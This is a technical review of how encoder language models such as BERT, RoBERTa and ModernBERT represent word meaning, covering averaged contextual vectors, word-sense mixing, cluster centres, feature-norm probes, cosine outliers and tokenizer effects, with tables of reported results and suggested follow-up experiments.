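In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) used masking to compare how much words and their contexts contribute to six relations, including "is a kind of" and "is part of". Context tended to matter more than the word itself in masked models like BERT and in diffusion models, but less in the causal model they tested, which reads only from left to right.

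Causal models also allow a comparison without a blank, because the vector just before a word contains information about the context but not about the word itself. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) trained a mapping from these earlier vectors to the vectors of the words that follow, then tested it on words outside the training data. The mapping predicted 8 to 21% of the effect, a pattern in the deepest layer that depends on particular combinations of words and classes. The rest required processing of the word itself. The method cannot be applied directly to BERT because BERT reads in both directions, so the vector before "banana" already contains information about "banana".

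## What the average loses: word senses and context-dependent properties

Averaging leaves one vector per word, whether or not the word is masked in the input. This works for "banana", which nearly always means the fruit. But "arm" can mean a limb or a weapon, and its average mixes the two senses in proportion to how often each occurs in the sampled sentences. Trott and Bergen (2022), in *Contextualized Sensorimotor Norms*, cite estimates that 7 to 15% of English words have unrelated meanings and that as many as 84% have several related ones.

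### An 80/20 mix

Suppose a layer has one coordinate for body parts and one for weapons. Occurrences of "arm" as a limb cluster around (1, 0), and occurrences as a weapon cluster around (0, 1). If 80% of the sampled sentences are about limbs, the average is

0.8 · (1, 0) + 0.2 · (0, 1) = (0.8, 0.2)

The table shows its cosine with three other invented vectors as the mix changes.

| Share of limb sentences | Average for "arm" | "leg" (1, 0) | "missile" (0, 1) | "holster" (1, 1) |
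|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| 80% | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.86 |
| 50% | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 20% | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.86 |

When 80% of the sentences use "arm" for the limb and 20% for the weapon, the average is still almost as close to "leg" as the limb sense alone would be, but the weapon sense has nearly vanished. At 50/50, the average falls midway between the clusters, and its nearest neighbour is "holster", which matches neither sense well. Collecting more sentences from the same corpus doesn't help. In small samples, the mix of senses also varies by chance. With ten sentences from an 80/20 corpus, about 11% of samples would contain no weapon uses, and about 3% would have the weapon sense in at least half the sentences.

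Mixing two senses of "arm" 80/20 distorts a linear probe's prediction more than the cosine with "leg". The probe's prediction for an average of vectors is the average of its predictions for each vector. If it would rate the limb sense 5.5 out of 6 for relevance to the body and the weapon sense 1.0, it would rate a mix of 80% limb and 20% weapon 4.6, and a mix of 20% limb and 80% weapon 1.9.

Real senses of a word usually have more in common than these two. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) compares the noun and verb uses of 138 words. BERT's vectors for the two uses of "work" overlap heavily, so averaging them should lose little. By contrast, people judged the noun and verb senses of "ring" to have nothing in common. BERT's agreement with such judgements improved up to about layer 4 and then stayed level.

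Layer 0 has no separate word senses for averaging to mix. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "current", whose electric, oceanic and banking uses can separate only in later layers. Averaging can therefore lose more information in those layers.

### Sentences chosen to fit the ratings

Turton and colleagues tested whether unwanted senses had lowered their scores on the 65 rated features. For each word, they hand-picked ten of the random news sentences they had already collected, choosing ones that used the word in the sense its ratings suggested, such as the limb for "arm". They then averaged and probed the vectors as before. The table gives mean R² for the best single layer.

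| | Random sentences | Ten chosen sentences |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.667 | 0.718 |
| BERT-large | 0.679 | 0.729 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.658 | 0.723 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.674 | 0.741 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.616 | 0.643 |

The gain of 0.050 for BERT-large accounts for about a sixth of the variation the probes had failed to predict. It is more impressive than it looks, because the original averages used 250 sentences, and averaging only ten random ones would make the typical sampling error five times as large.

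However, the people who picked the sentences knew the ratings, including those of the test words. Someone who knows that "banana" scored high for taste might prefer sentences about eating bananas, even though the word has only one common sense. The vectors would then contain information about the ratings themselves. Hand-picking probably also removed surnames, titles and other odd uses. Turton and colleagues attribute the gain to the removal of unrelated uses, which is likely part of the explanation, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain it accounts for.

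A cleaner version would have someone use a dictionary definition to choose the sentences, without seeing any scores. Comparing words like "arm" with words that have only one sense would also help. If the gain comes from removing the wrong senses, it should be much larger for words like "arm".

### The same word with two ratings

A word's properties can also change when its sense does not. Trott and Bergen give the example of peeling a lemon and putting one in a bag. The fruit is the same, but its smell and taste matter more when someone peels it.

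Turton and colleagues next used 774 pairs of a property word and an object. Each property word appeared with two objects, and people had rated it from 0 to 5 on five senses for each pairing. "Abrasive" scored 4.81 for touch with "sandpaper" but 2.37 with "lava". They fed each two-word phrase to the model, took the property word's vector and trained a small network to predict the ratings from it. In a second condition, they replaced each property word's two vectors with their mean.

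| R², best layer for each sense | BERT-large, two contexts averaged | BERT-large, contexts separate |
|---|---|---|
| Sight | 0.532 | 0.652 |
| Hearing | 0.722 | 0.793 |
| Touch | 0.556 | 0.660 |
| Taste | 0.611 | 0.800 |
| Smell | 0.610 | 0.740 |
| Mean | 0.607 | 0.729 |

RoBERTa-large reached a mean of 0.717 with separate vectors and also did worse with averaged ones.

Averaging was bound to lose something here. A probe that receives the same vector for both phrases has to give the same answer twice, so its best answer for the touch rating of "abrasive" is 3.59, which is wrong by 1.22 each time. If the two ratings of a word have a correlation of ρ across the dataset, the highest R² such a probe can reach is about

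(1 + ρ) / 2

For ρ = 0.6 that is 0.80. What the experiment adds is that BERT's separate vectors do contain information about the difference.

The size of the gap is less certain. Turton and colleagues do not say whether they kept a word's two phrases in the same cross-validation fold. If they split the phrases at random, most averaged test vectors also appeared in training, paired with the rating for the other object. A network that memorised those ratings would reach an R² of only 2ρ − 1, or 0.20 in the example, so memorisation could have lowered the averaged scores.

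It is also unclear what the separate vectors encode. After a few layers of attention, the vector for "abrasive" in "abrasive sandpaper" contains information about sandpaper, and a probe might predict the touch rating from that alone. *Systematic polysemy in adjective-noun combination in contextual word embeddings* (Goodale and Mascarenhas) offers some evidence that the encoded meaning of the adjective itself changes. A skilled surgeon and a skilled carpenter are skilled in different ways, while a French surgeon and a French carpenter are French in the same way. BERT's vectors for adjectives vary in a way that reflects this distinction. If they varied only because they contained information about the nouns, "French" should vary about as much as "skilled".

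### Several cluster centres per word

One alternative to a single average is to sort a word's contextual vectors into groups and average within each group. Chronis and Erk (2020) did this with base BERT in *When is a bishop not like a rook?*. They took up to 100 sentences per word from the British National Corpus and ran k-means clustering on the word's vectors at each layer, with K from 1 to 10. K-means assigns each vector to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats. With K = 1, this gives the ordinary average.

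To compare two words, they took the highest cosine between any centre of one and any centre of the other:

MaxSim(w, w′) = max over j, k of cos(π_j(w), π_k(w′))

Here π_j(w) is the j-th centre of word w. The paper's title shows why it takes the maximum over pairs of centres, since comparing "bishop" with "rabbi" brings out the clergyman, and with "rook" the chess piece. Averaging over all pairs did worse than taking the maximum on every test.

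These are the best results. (Chronis and Erk number the layers from 0 to 11 and leave out the input embedding, so their layer 7 is layer 8 here.)

| Test | What people rated | Best layer | K | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimVerb-3500 | similarity | 8 | 7 | 0.531 |
| SimLex-999 | similarity | 9 | 5 | 0.608 |
| WordSim-353, similarity pairs | similarity | 10 | 8 | 0.826 |
| WordSim-353, relatedness pairs | relatedness | 12 | 7 | 0.665 |
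| YP-130 | relatedness | 12 | 9 | 0.715 |
| MEN | relatedness | 12 | 9 | 0.793 |

Chronis and Erk recommend layer 8 for similarity and layer 12 for relatedness, which also links words such as "car" and "gasoline". The division isn't sharp, since layer 12 scored 0.825 on the WordSim similarity pairs, almost the same as layer 10. They avoided choosing K by pooling the centres from all clusterings up to K = 9. At the recommended layers, this gave 0.605 on SimLex-999 and 0.781 on MEN.

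Clustering helped most in the later layers. On MEN, it improved scores from layer 9 upwards, made little difference in the first two layers and slightly lowered scores in the layers between. One would expect this if word senses become more distinct in later layers.

Chronis and Erk contrast the late peaks of their clusters with the early peaks that Bommasani and colleagues found for plain averages, and suggest that averaging destroys the contextual information in the later layers. But the plain averages of Sajjad and colleagues also peaked late, at layer 8 or 9 of the same model, so a late peak does not require clusters. The clusters' advantage on SimLex-999 over a well-corrected average may therefore be nearer 0.04 than the 0.10 suggested by Bommasani and colleagues' results, though this estimate is rough because the studies used different sentences. Chronis and Erk also did not correct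 their cosines, and doing so might raise their scores.

Taking the maximum tends to overestimate similarity. In the earlier example, "arm" with two centres has a similarity of 1.00 to both "leg" and "missile". With more centres per word, some pair is more likely to be close by chance. Chronis and Erk found that scores declined slowly once K passed its best value, and they suspect this overestimation is the cause.

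### Clusters are not senses

With three clusters, the sentences for "river" split into those about the natural feature, those where the word is part of a name ("the River Doon") and those where it modifies another noun ("river dolphin"). Only the first is close to a dictionary sense. Separating the others still helps, because they no longer pull the main cluster's centre away from "stream".

Word form can also affect the clusters. *Explaining and Improving BERT Performance on Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (2021) found that clusters of BERT vectors in English and German followed the exact form of the word more than its meaning, especially in the lower layers. A researcher who pools "arm" and "arms" could easily get separate clusters for the singular and the plural. This shouldn't affect Chronis and Erk's results, because they sampled one form at a time.

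Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch (2026), in *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved*, tested how well automatic methods recover senses on a natural mix of words with one sense and words with several. Older tests had favoured words with many senses. No unsupervised method, including clustering of BERT-type vectors, beat putting all of a word's occurrences in one cluster. Methods that drew on Wiktionary did better. The result is compatible with Chronis and Erk's, since their clusters only had to improve similarity scores, but it means that splitting every word by default will often separate occurrences that share a sense.

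Clustering preserves information about how widely a word's vectors scatter, which an average discards. Chronis and Erk measured the average distance between vectors in the same cluster for 1,028 words and compared it with concreteness ratings. From layer 8 upwards, abstract words scattered more. The correlation was modest, strongest at −0.264 in layer 10, and in layers 2 to 6 it was mostly in the opposite direction. They do not explain the reversal.

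### Training a predictor on several vectors

Cluster centres create a labelling problem for probes. If "arm" has five centres but only one set of ratings, the ratings may fit only some of the centres, and there is no record of which ones. This is a case of multi-instance learning, where a label applies to a group of examples rather than to each one.

In *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions*, Chronis, Mahowald and Erk (2023) adapted two predictors to use five centres per word from base BERT. The first was a neural network that learned how much weight to give each centre. The second was partial least squares regression, which compresses vectors and features into components that vary together. For the regression, they treated each centre as a separate training example and gave all five of a word's centres the same features.

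They used the Binder ratings and two collections of listed features. The McRae norms cover 541 concrete nouns, and the Buchanan norms cover more than 4,000 words, including verbs and abstract nouns. The score for the listed features is mean average precision, cut off at the number of features people had listed. The score for the Binder ratings is squared error, so lower is better.

| Norms | Predictor | One average | Five centres |
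|---|---|---|---|
| McRae (precision) | regression | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| McRae (precision) | network | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Buchanan (precision) | regression | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Buchanan (precision) | network | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Binder (error) | regression | 2.37 | 2.32 |
| Binder (error) | network | 0.88 | 0.82 |

Except in the regression on the Buchanan norms, the centres performed little or no better than the plain average, so the average was nearly always good enough for predicting the features of a word type.

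Chronis and colleagues mainly aimed to apply the trained predictors to single occurrences. For about a million pairs of occurrences of the same noun, they checked whether the predicted features differed more when the dictionary senses were further apart. With the regression on McRae features, the correlation was 0.41 after training on five centres and 0.39 after training on averages. BERT's own vectors also gave 0.41.

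The McRae norms have separate entries for some words with two meanings, such as a hose for water and hose for the legs, which allowed a more direct test. Chronis and colleagues left these words out of training, predicted their features in real sentences, and compared the predictions with the entry for the meaning used in each sentence. The regression scored 0.50 with either kind of training vector.

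So a predictor can learn from averages and still tell senses apart when applied to single occurrences. Turton and colleagues had found something similar with their 65 features. They used networks trained on averaged vectors to predict a word's features in each of two sentences, then used the cosine between the predictions to judge whether the word had the same sense in both. This method was 67% accurate, compared with 68% for BERT-large's raw vectors at the best layer.

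A single average over all uses of "fire" would blur the differences between its senses. The most distinctive predicted Buchanan features included "weapon", "kill" and "loud" for a cluster about gunfire, and "food" and "wood" for a cluster about cooking fires. The McRae predictor did worse on figurative uses, for which its top feature was "has legs", presumably because it was trained only on concrete nouns.

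A word's grammatical role also changes its predicted features. Chronis and colleagues swapped the subject and object in 486 sentences such as "a chambermaid stuck her head around the corner". Words moved into subject position got higher predicted ratings on features related to people and movement, and words moved out of it got lower ones. An average over many sentences would give "head" a single value for each of these features. Chronis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the effect may come from the predictor rather than BERT. They add that clusters from the British National Corpus often differ from those found in Wikipedia, so the method also depends on the corpus.

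### Do the ratings describe an average?

Defenders of averaging can reasonably reply that most feature norms come from people who saw each word on its own. If those people's ratings blend a word's senses, the right match is an averaged vector rather than a vector for one sense.

Trott and Bergen asked students to rate 112 ambiguous words, each in four sentences, on six perceptual senses and five parts of the body. They compared the results with the Lancaster norms, in which people rated about 40,000 words without context. The ratings for "market" in "fish market" and "flea market" were fairly close to those for the word without context. In "housing market" and "stock market", they were much lower on almost every scale, especially vision. Across all the words, the more dominant a word sense was, the closer its ratings were to those without context.

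That finding fits two accounts. Raters may have thought only of the dominant sense, or they may have blended the senses and given the dominant one the most weight, as an 80/20 average does. Trott and Bergen report that dominant senses tended to get stronger ratings than the bare word, which hints at blending. But simply putting a word in a sentence can make it more vivid, and the two sets of ratings came from different people.

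Even if raters blend a word's senses, they may not weight them as a corpus does. Trott and Bergen found that uses with stronger sensory associations were also more dominant. News covers stock markets far more than fish markets, so an average over news contexts would lean towards the abstract sense of "market", while raters would lean towards the concrete one. For ratings of sight or touch, this would be a systematic error, and sampling more news would not reduce it. The filter that Li and colleagues used against idiosyncratic sentences would not reduce it either, because the contexts of "stock market" resemble those of other financial words.

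Tikhomirova and Wulff's results favour averaging in practice, because averages did slightly better than the question template, even though the template is closer to what raters saw. But many of their measures are usage counts, which include every sense of a word. For these measures, an average over a representative corpus is also the correct vector in principle.

For concreteness, valence or edibility, the average is a fair match to the ratings when the same sense dominates both the corpus and the raters' judgements, as with "banana". It misleads when the corpus and the raters favour different senses, or when the raters were shown a particular sense. The Binder ratings may be an example of the latter, though accounts differ on whether the raters saw example sentences. No type-level vector is suitable for questions about a word in a particular sentence, such as how abrasive the lava is.

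A researcher can check for mixing without clustering by applying the trained probe to each occurrence's vector. If the probe is linear, the mean of these predictions equals the prediction for the averaged vector. The spread of the predictions shows whether that mean describes most uses of "market" or lies between two groups of uses.

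## BERT and RoBERTa compared

BERT and RoBERTa score almost the same at their best layers when a probe is trained on vectors averaged over contexts. They differ much more in cosine comparisons, in their lowest layers, and on words presented without a sentence.

### Scores at the best layer

Bommasani and colleagues compared the models by cosine, with 100,000 sentences shared among 2,005 words. The best layer is in brackets.

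| Model | RG65 | WS353 | SimLex-999 | SimVerb-3500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.698 (1) | 0.702 (1) | 0.501 (3) | 0.349 (3) |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.660 (0) | 0.692 (0) | 0.510 (0) | 0.421 (0) |
| BERT-large | 0.775 (2) | 0.718 (6) | 0.504 (1) | 0.369 (9) |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.709 (7) | 0.656 (6) | 0.496 (0) | 0.380 (0) |

Neither model scores higher on every test. RoBERTa-base's best layer is layer 0 on all four tests, so none of its twelve attention layers brought its cosines closer to the human ratings. Its only large lead is on verbs, and averaging over more sentences would probably shrink it. Layer 0 vectors vary little between sentences and need little averaging, but BERT-base's verb score rose to 0.395 with ten times as many sentences. If RoBERTa's score stayed the same, its lead would fall from 0.071 to 0.026.

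BERT-large does better than BERT-base on all four tests, but RoBERTa-large does worse than RoBERTa-base on three of them. Turton and colleagues found that the larger version of each model did significantly better when they used trained probes. RoBERTa-large therefore seems to contain more information about words than RoBERTa-base, but in a form that cosine similarity captures poorly.

The same probes show how close the two models are. The first four rows give R² for the best single layer on the 65 rated features. The last two rows cover the five sense ratings of words in phrases such as "abrasive lava", using the best layer for each sense.

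| Vectors | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Base, random sentences | 0.667 | 0.658 |
| Large, random sentences | 0.679 | 0.674 |
| Base, hand-picked sentences | 0.718 | 0.723 |
| Large, hand-picked sentences | 0.729 | 0.741 |
| Large, two-word phrases kept separate | 0.729 | 0.717 |
| Large, two-word phrases averaged | 0.607 | 0.556 |

With random sentences, the difference between BERT and RoBERTa was not statistically significant at either model size. Changing the sentences put RoBERTa ahead, and moving to two-word phrases put BERT ahead again. How subwords are combined matters about as much as the choice of model. RoBERTa-base did best with the mean of the subwords and BERT-base with the last subword, so using the best method for each widens BERT's lead from 0.009 to 0.013.

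Tikhomirova and Wulff, however, found a small advantage for RoBERTa-large on their 58 properties. With averaged vectors, its best layer reached a raw R² of 0.56, compared with 0.54 for the best layer of BERT-large.

### Cosines in a narrow range

Cosine similarity is high between nearly all words in RoBERTa, unlike in BERT. In the bias measurements by Bommasani and colleagues, the average absolute cosine between names of professions and gendered words at layer 3 was 0.32 in BERT-base and 0.85 in RoBERTa-base.

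Suppose each vector has length 1 and consists of a part that all words share, with squared length m, and a part of its own at right angles to it. If the words' own parts have a cosine of k, the cosine of the whole vectors is

m + (1 − m) · k

With the two averages above as rough values of m, a difference of 0.5 in k becomes 0.34 in BERT but only 0.07 in RoBERTa, 4.7 times smaller.

The cosine version of Garg's estimator, a difference between two cosines, gives 0.031 for BERT-base and 0.008 for RoBERTa-base, which makes RoBERTa look much less biased. BERT's value is 3.8 times RoBERTa's here, 4.5 times with another list of gendered words and 5.4 times for religion. The formula predicts ratios between 4.5 and 4.7, so a difference in scale could explain almost all of RoBERTa's apparently low bias.

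Outlier dimensions can lower a similarity score, unlike compression that affects all cosines equally. Timkey and van Schijndel found that these dimensions distort RoBERTa-base's cosines far more from layer 1 upwards than at layer 0, which is probably why the model's similarity scores peak at layer 0.

### Layer by layer on classes of nouns

Li and colleagues published scores for every layer of BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, using averages over contexts with the noun left visible. The scores below are mean average precision on the test nouns. The input row uses the subword embeddings without position or sentence information.

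| Layer | X-McRae: BERT | X-McRae: RoBERTa | WordNet: BERT | WordNet: RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 69.1 | 39.9 | 33.3 | 45.6 |
| 1 | 64.5 | 37.2 | 33.7 | 41.4 |
| 4 | 68.1 | 50.7 | 39.1 | 44.7 |
| 8 | 70.1 | 64.0 | 46.7 | 51.0 |
| 12 | 70.8 | 65.4 | 43.7 | 50.0 |
| 16 | 71.2 | 64.8 | 44.7 | 51.0 |
| 20 | 71.9 | 66.6 | 44.8 | 52.2 |
| 23 | 70.1 | 69.2 | 44.4 | 51.9 |
| 24 | 69.4 | 65.2 | 42.5 | 53.0 |

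On the commonsense properties of X-McRae, BERT scores well from the earliest layers and improves little. RoBERTa starts almost 30 points lower and closes most of the gap by layer 8. The same contrast appears in the separate data that Li and colleagues used to choose a layer. BERT's score there rises from 56.8 at layer 1 to 68.9 at layer 22, while RoBERTa's rises from 37.2 to 66.9 at layer 19 and then falls to 60.7 at layer 24.

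RoBERTa outperforms BERT at every layer on the broad WordNet classes, such as person and plant. The other datasets show the same pattern. The results in the masked columns come from the last layer, with the noun hidden and no filtering.

| Dataset | Input: BERT | Input: RoBERTa | Chosen layer: BERT | Chosen layer: RoBERTa | Masked: BERT | Masked: RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-McRae | 69.1 | 39.9 | 70.4 | 65.2 | 72.5 | 72.1 |
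| CSLB | 56.5 | 36.6 | 62.7 | 60.5 | 59.3 | 54.6 |
| Morrow | 54.7 | 31.5 | 78.5 | 79.0 | 77.5 | 72.4 |
| WordNet | 33.3 | 45.6 | 46.7 | 53.0 | 66.5 | 62.3 |
| BabelNet | 29.3 | 33.0 | 43.4 | 43.4 | 57.4 | 53.2 |

At the input, BERT scores 20 to 29 points higher than RoBERTa on the three datasets of mostly everyday nouns, but lower on the two large datasets. At a well-chosen layer, the two models differ by at most 7 points on any dataset. Small gaps mean little, because Li and colleagues report two sets of scores for BERT's last layer that differ by up to 3 points.

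### Best by cosine, among the worst by probe

RoBERTa-base does best at layer 0 on similarity tests scored by cosine, but RoBERTa-large's lowest layers do worst when Li and colleagues probe them for commonsense properties. Some of this conflict comes from comparing models of different sizes. RoBERTa-large does best at layer 0 on only two of the four similarity tests, and Li and colleagues did not test the base models.

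Outliers can explain most of the remaining differences between results for RoBERTa. They distort cosine similarities in the higher layers but barely affect a linear probe, so layer 0 can score highest on a similarity test even if another layer contains more information about words.

The gap between the two models' input embeddings needs another explanation. By cosine, RoBERTa-large's layer 0 scores 0.496 on SimLex-999, close to the 0.504 of BERT-large's best layer. With the probe on X-McRae, however, RoBERTa's input embeddings score 29 points below BERT's. If both studies used equivalent vectors, it would be strange for RoBERTa's to match BERT's by cosine but do so much worse with the probe, which is more flexible than cosine.

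Outliers probably didn't cause that failure. Li and colleagues describe their classifier as linear, but they also tuned gamma, a setting that only affects classifiers with curved boundaries. If they used a curved boundary, the classifier depended on distances between vectors, and outliers could have harmed it. But RoBERTa has strong outliers at all its higher layers too, and the X-McRae score still rises to 66.7 by layer 10.

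The overall length of the vectors is also unlikely to be the cause. Making every vector k times longer affects this kind of linear classifier in the same way as multiplying its penalty setting by k². Li and colleagues tried settings from 0.1 to 100, a wide enough range to offset a 32-fold difference in length.

Tikhomirova and Wulff's probe scores make the gap look even odder. With vectors averaged over real sentences, RoBERTa-large scored slightly higher than BERT-large even at the first layer. In that study, RoBERTa's lowest layers were weak only when the researchers fed in words alone.

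### The tokenizers

RoBERTa's tokenizer treats a preceding space as part of a word and distinguishes uppercase from lowercase letters. The BERT that Li and colleagues used converts all text to lowercase. "Dog" at the start of a text, "dog" in the middle of one and "DOG" in a headline therefore share one embedding in that BERT but have several in RoBERTa.

In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) used k-means to sort the embeddings of all 50,265 entries in RoBERTa-base's vocabulary, without sentence context or position information, into 200 clusters. They found 67 clusters with a clear theme, including animals, body parts, food and words about smell.

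They then tested whether the clusters differed in five kinds of human rating. For each cluster, they calculated how probable its spread of ratings would be if its words were a random sample, and compared the result with 100,000 random samples of the same size. One cluster contained negative words such as "horrible" and "disgusting". In that cluster, 79% of the rated words scored below 4 on a nine-point scale of pleasantness, compared with 18% of rated words overall. These are the numbers of clusters with an improbable spread:

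| Rating | Clusters out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Concreteness | 60 |
| Age of acquisition | 36 |
| Valence | 27 |
| Iconicity | 9 |
| Taboo | 6 |

Two of the six clusters for taboo contained only one rated word each, so Grindrod and Grindrod discount them. They also warn that a cluster may reflect another property that correlates with the rating. They did not test BERT, so their results cannot show which model's embeddings contain more information about word properties. But these clusters would be hard to explain if RoBERTa's input embeddings were arbitrary labels and later layers added all the meaning.

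A word's written form also affects which cluster it falls in. RoBERTa has two clusters for colours and flavours, one led by the capitalised "Blue", "Chocolate" and "Green" and the other by the lowercase "orange", "chocolate" and "wooden". "John" and "Michael" appear in one cluster with a preceding space and in another without. A researcher who looks up the wrong form of a word can get a vector from a different part of the space.

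More often, the wrong form has no entry at all and the tokenizer splits it. This may be what happened to RoBERTa in the study by Li and colleagues. If their code passed each noun to the tokenizer without its space, RoBERTa would have split many everyday nouns that BERT kept whole. Three findings fit:

- RoBERTa's deficit at the input is large for everyday nouns, which BERT mostly keeps whole.
- RoBERTa improves steeply over the first ten layers, as Garí Soler and colleagues found for split words in general.
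- Tikhomirova and Wulff saw a similar deficit for words without a sentence, and none for words in real sentences.

A missing space could also help to explain RoBERTa's lead on WordNet. The negative training examples were random nouns from BERT's vocabulary, so BERT's classifiers may have wrongly learned to tell split words from whole ones. If the missing space made RoBERTa split words in both the positive and negative examples, splitting would be a much weaker false clue for its classifiers. Even with the spaces in place, the clue would be somewhat weaker than for BERT because the two vocabularies differ.

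Masking the noun removes the clue altogether, so it should help BERT more than RoBERTa. At the last layer, masking raises BERT's WordNet score by 20.9 points and RoBERTa's by 9.3. On BabelNet, the gains are 18.7 and 12.0 points.

This explanation is an inference. Li and colleagues took most of their vectors from full sentences, where nearly every noun has a space before it, so the problem would arise only if their code dropped that space. RoBERTa's lower layers may instead really be worse for commonsense properties, and Tikhomirova and Wulff may have missed this because so many of their 58 measures concern frequency and word recognition. Li and colleagues released their code, so someone could check whether it dropped the spaces.

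RoBERTa's vocabulary has 20,000 more entries than BERT's, but many of them are variants of the same word, so the size of a vocabulary does not show how often words are split. Grindrod and Grindrod found an entry in any form in RoBERTa's vocabulary for only a third of the 37,058 words in a list with concreteness ratings, but for 63% of the 13,915 words with valence ratings. A comparison of the two models can therefore depend on the word list, even when the property is the same.

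### More training text, no clear gain

Probes show little sign that RoBERTa carries more information about word meaning than BERT, even though it was trained on ten times as much text. Turton and colleagues note that RoBERTa outperforms BERT on many language tasks but did not do so on their rated features.

The masked averages give a somewhat cleaner comparison, because the tokenizer cannot split a hidden noun. BERT leads on all five datasets, by 0.4 points on X-McRae and by 4 to 5 on the others. With the filter for idiosyncratic sentences, RoBERTa leads by 1.3 points on X-McRae, the two are level on Morrow, and BERT leads by 2 to 4 points on the other three. So RoBERTa's extra training did not make it better at inferring what kind of thing a hidden noun is, at least from Wikipedia sentences. BERT may have had an advantage there, since Wikipedia made up a much larger share of its training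 text than of RoBERTa's.

None of this isolates the effect of training. More training text might have improved RoBERTa while another change, such as the new tokenizer, made it worse.

### RoBERTa's last layer

RoBERTa-large's score on X-McRae drops by 4 points between layers 23 and 24, while BERT-large's drops by less than 1. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026), a study of the base RoBERTa, suggests a reason. The researchers added a blank to the end of 2,398 unfinished sentences and treated the blank's vector at every layer as if it were the final one. RoBERTa uses the same embeddings for input words and for predicting words, so the researchers could turn any layer's vector into a ranking of the vocabulary. They then counted how many of the top ten entries were real words.

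The share was high in the bottom and top layers and low in the middle ones, where the highest-ranked entries were mostly rare strings of characters or punctuation. In a second test, on sentences that people had completed, the probability of their answers changed sharply between the last two layers. RoBERTa seems to do much of the conversion into word predictions at the end, which could make its last layer less suitable for some probes. On WordNet, however, the last layer was RoBERTa's best.

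The high share at layer 0 is less informative than it appears, because a blank there has the same vector in every sentence apart from its position. The ranking can therefore only reflect which words have embeddings similar to the blank's.

RoBERTa-large's middle layers carry information about words despite their low share, since probes predict commonsense properties from them nearly as well as from the upper layers. A probe learns its own directions from the data, whereas this method can only use the directions of the output vocabulary. But Buxó-Lugo and colleagues studied blanks rather than visible words, used a smaller model, and did not include BERT. Whether BERT converts its vectors more gradually is an open question.

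### ModernBERT and relations between words

ModernBERT is a newer encoder that, like BERT, reads text in both directions. Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, compared it with RoBERTa and GloVe on 40 relations between words, such as a noun and its plural or a country and its language. They gave ModernBERT and RoBERTa each word on its own and used the output of the final layer.

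For each relation, they joined the vectors of two words end to end and looked for a matrix that maps related pairs as close to zero as possible while keeping every unrelated pair at a length of at least 1. The error is the average squared length of the related pairs after this mapping.

| Relations | GloVe | RoBERTa | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection ("dog", "dogs") | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Derivation ("happy", "happiness") | 0 | 0 | 0 |
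| Encyclopedic (country and language) | 0.470 | 0.469 | 0.455 |
| Lexicographic (part and whole) | 0.920 | 0.814 | 0.836 |

Nedumpozhimana and colleagues conclude that the models encode inflection and derivation linearly and the other relations less so. The method makes that result almost inevitable, because it measures the error on the same pairs it used to find the matrix. No derivational relation had more than 202 related pairs, while two joined RoBERTa vectors have at least 1,536 coordinates. The matrix can therefore map every related pair to zero and act only on the many remaining directions. Even random vectors would normally reach zero error, as long as each word had only one partner.

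When words share partners, some error can be unavoidable. English is a language of both India and Britain, and

(Britain, Hindi) = (Britain, English) + (India, Hindi) − (India, English)

In any model, a matrix that sends the three related pairs on the right to zero must also send the unrelated pair "Britain" and "Hindi" to zero. The errors may therefore depend mainly on how the words pair up, which would explain why three such different models score almost the same on encyclopedic relations. GloVe's larger error on lexicographic relations may come from its shorter vectors, since a joined pair of them has only 600 coordinates, which leaves no spare directions when a relation has over 900 pairs.

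The remaining differences between RoBERTa and ModernBERT are small and go in opposite directions. Testing the matrix on new pairs, with random vectors as a baseline, would show whether these differences are meaningful. So far, this comparison gives no reason to think ModernBERT represents word properties better than RoBERTa.

### An experiment to separate the causes

A researcher could test the tokenizer explanation without any new training by taking the X-McRae nouns that both tokenizers keep as a single token after a space, and extracting RoBERTa's vectors for each noun with and without the space, and with and without a capital letter. BERT should be tested with the same sentences and probe. If RoBERTa's score at layer 0 is close to BERT's with the space and falls to around 40 without it, the tokenizer is responsible for most of the gap. If the score stays near 40 with the space, RoBERTa's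 embeddings do make commonsense properties harder to read.

Running the similarity tests on the same vectors before and after standardising them would measure the effect of outliers. Standardising should raise RoBERTa's cosine scores in the layers above layer 0 and barely change the performance of a well-tuned linear probe. If layer 0 still had the best cosine score afterwards, outliers could not be the main reason for its lead.

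Isolating the effect of training is more expensive because it would take at least four new models with the same architecture, one for each combination of tokenizer and text collection (small or large). Luo and colleagues trained two RoBERTa models on Wikipedia to study outliers, so a university group could train the two models that use the small collection.
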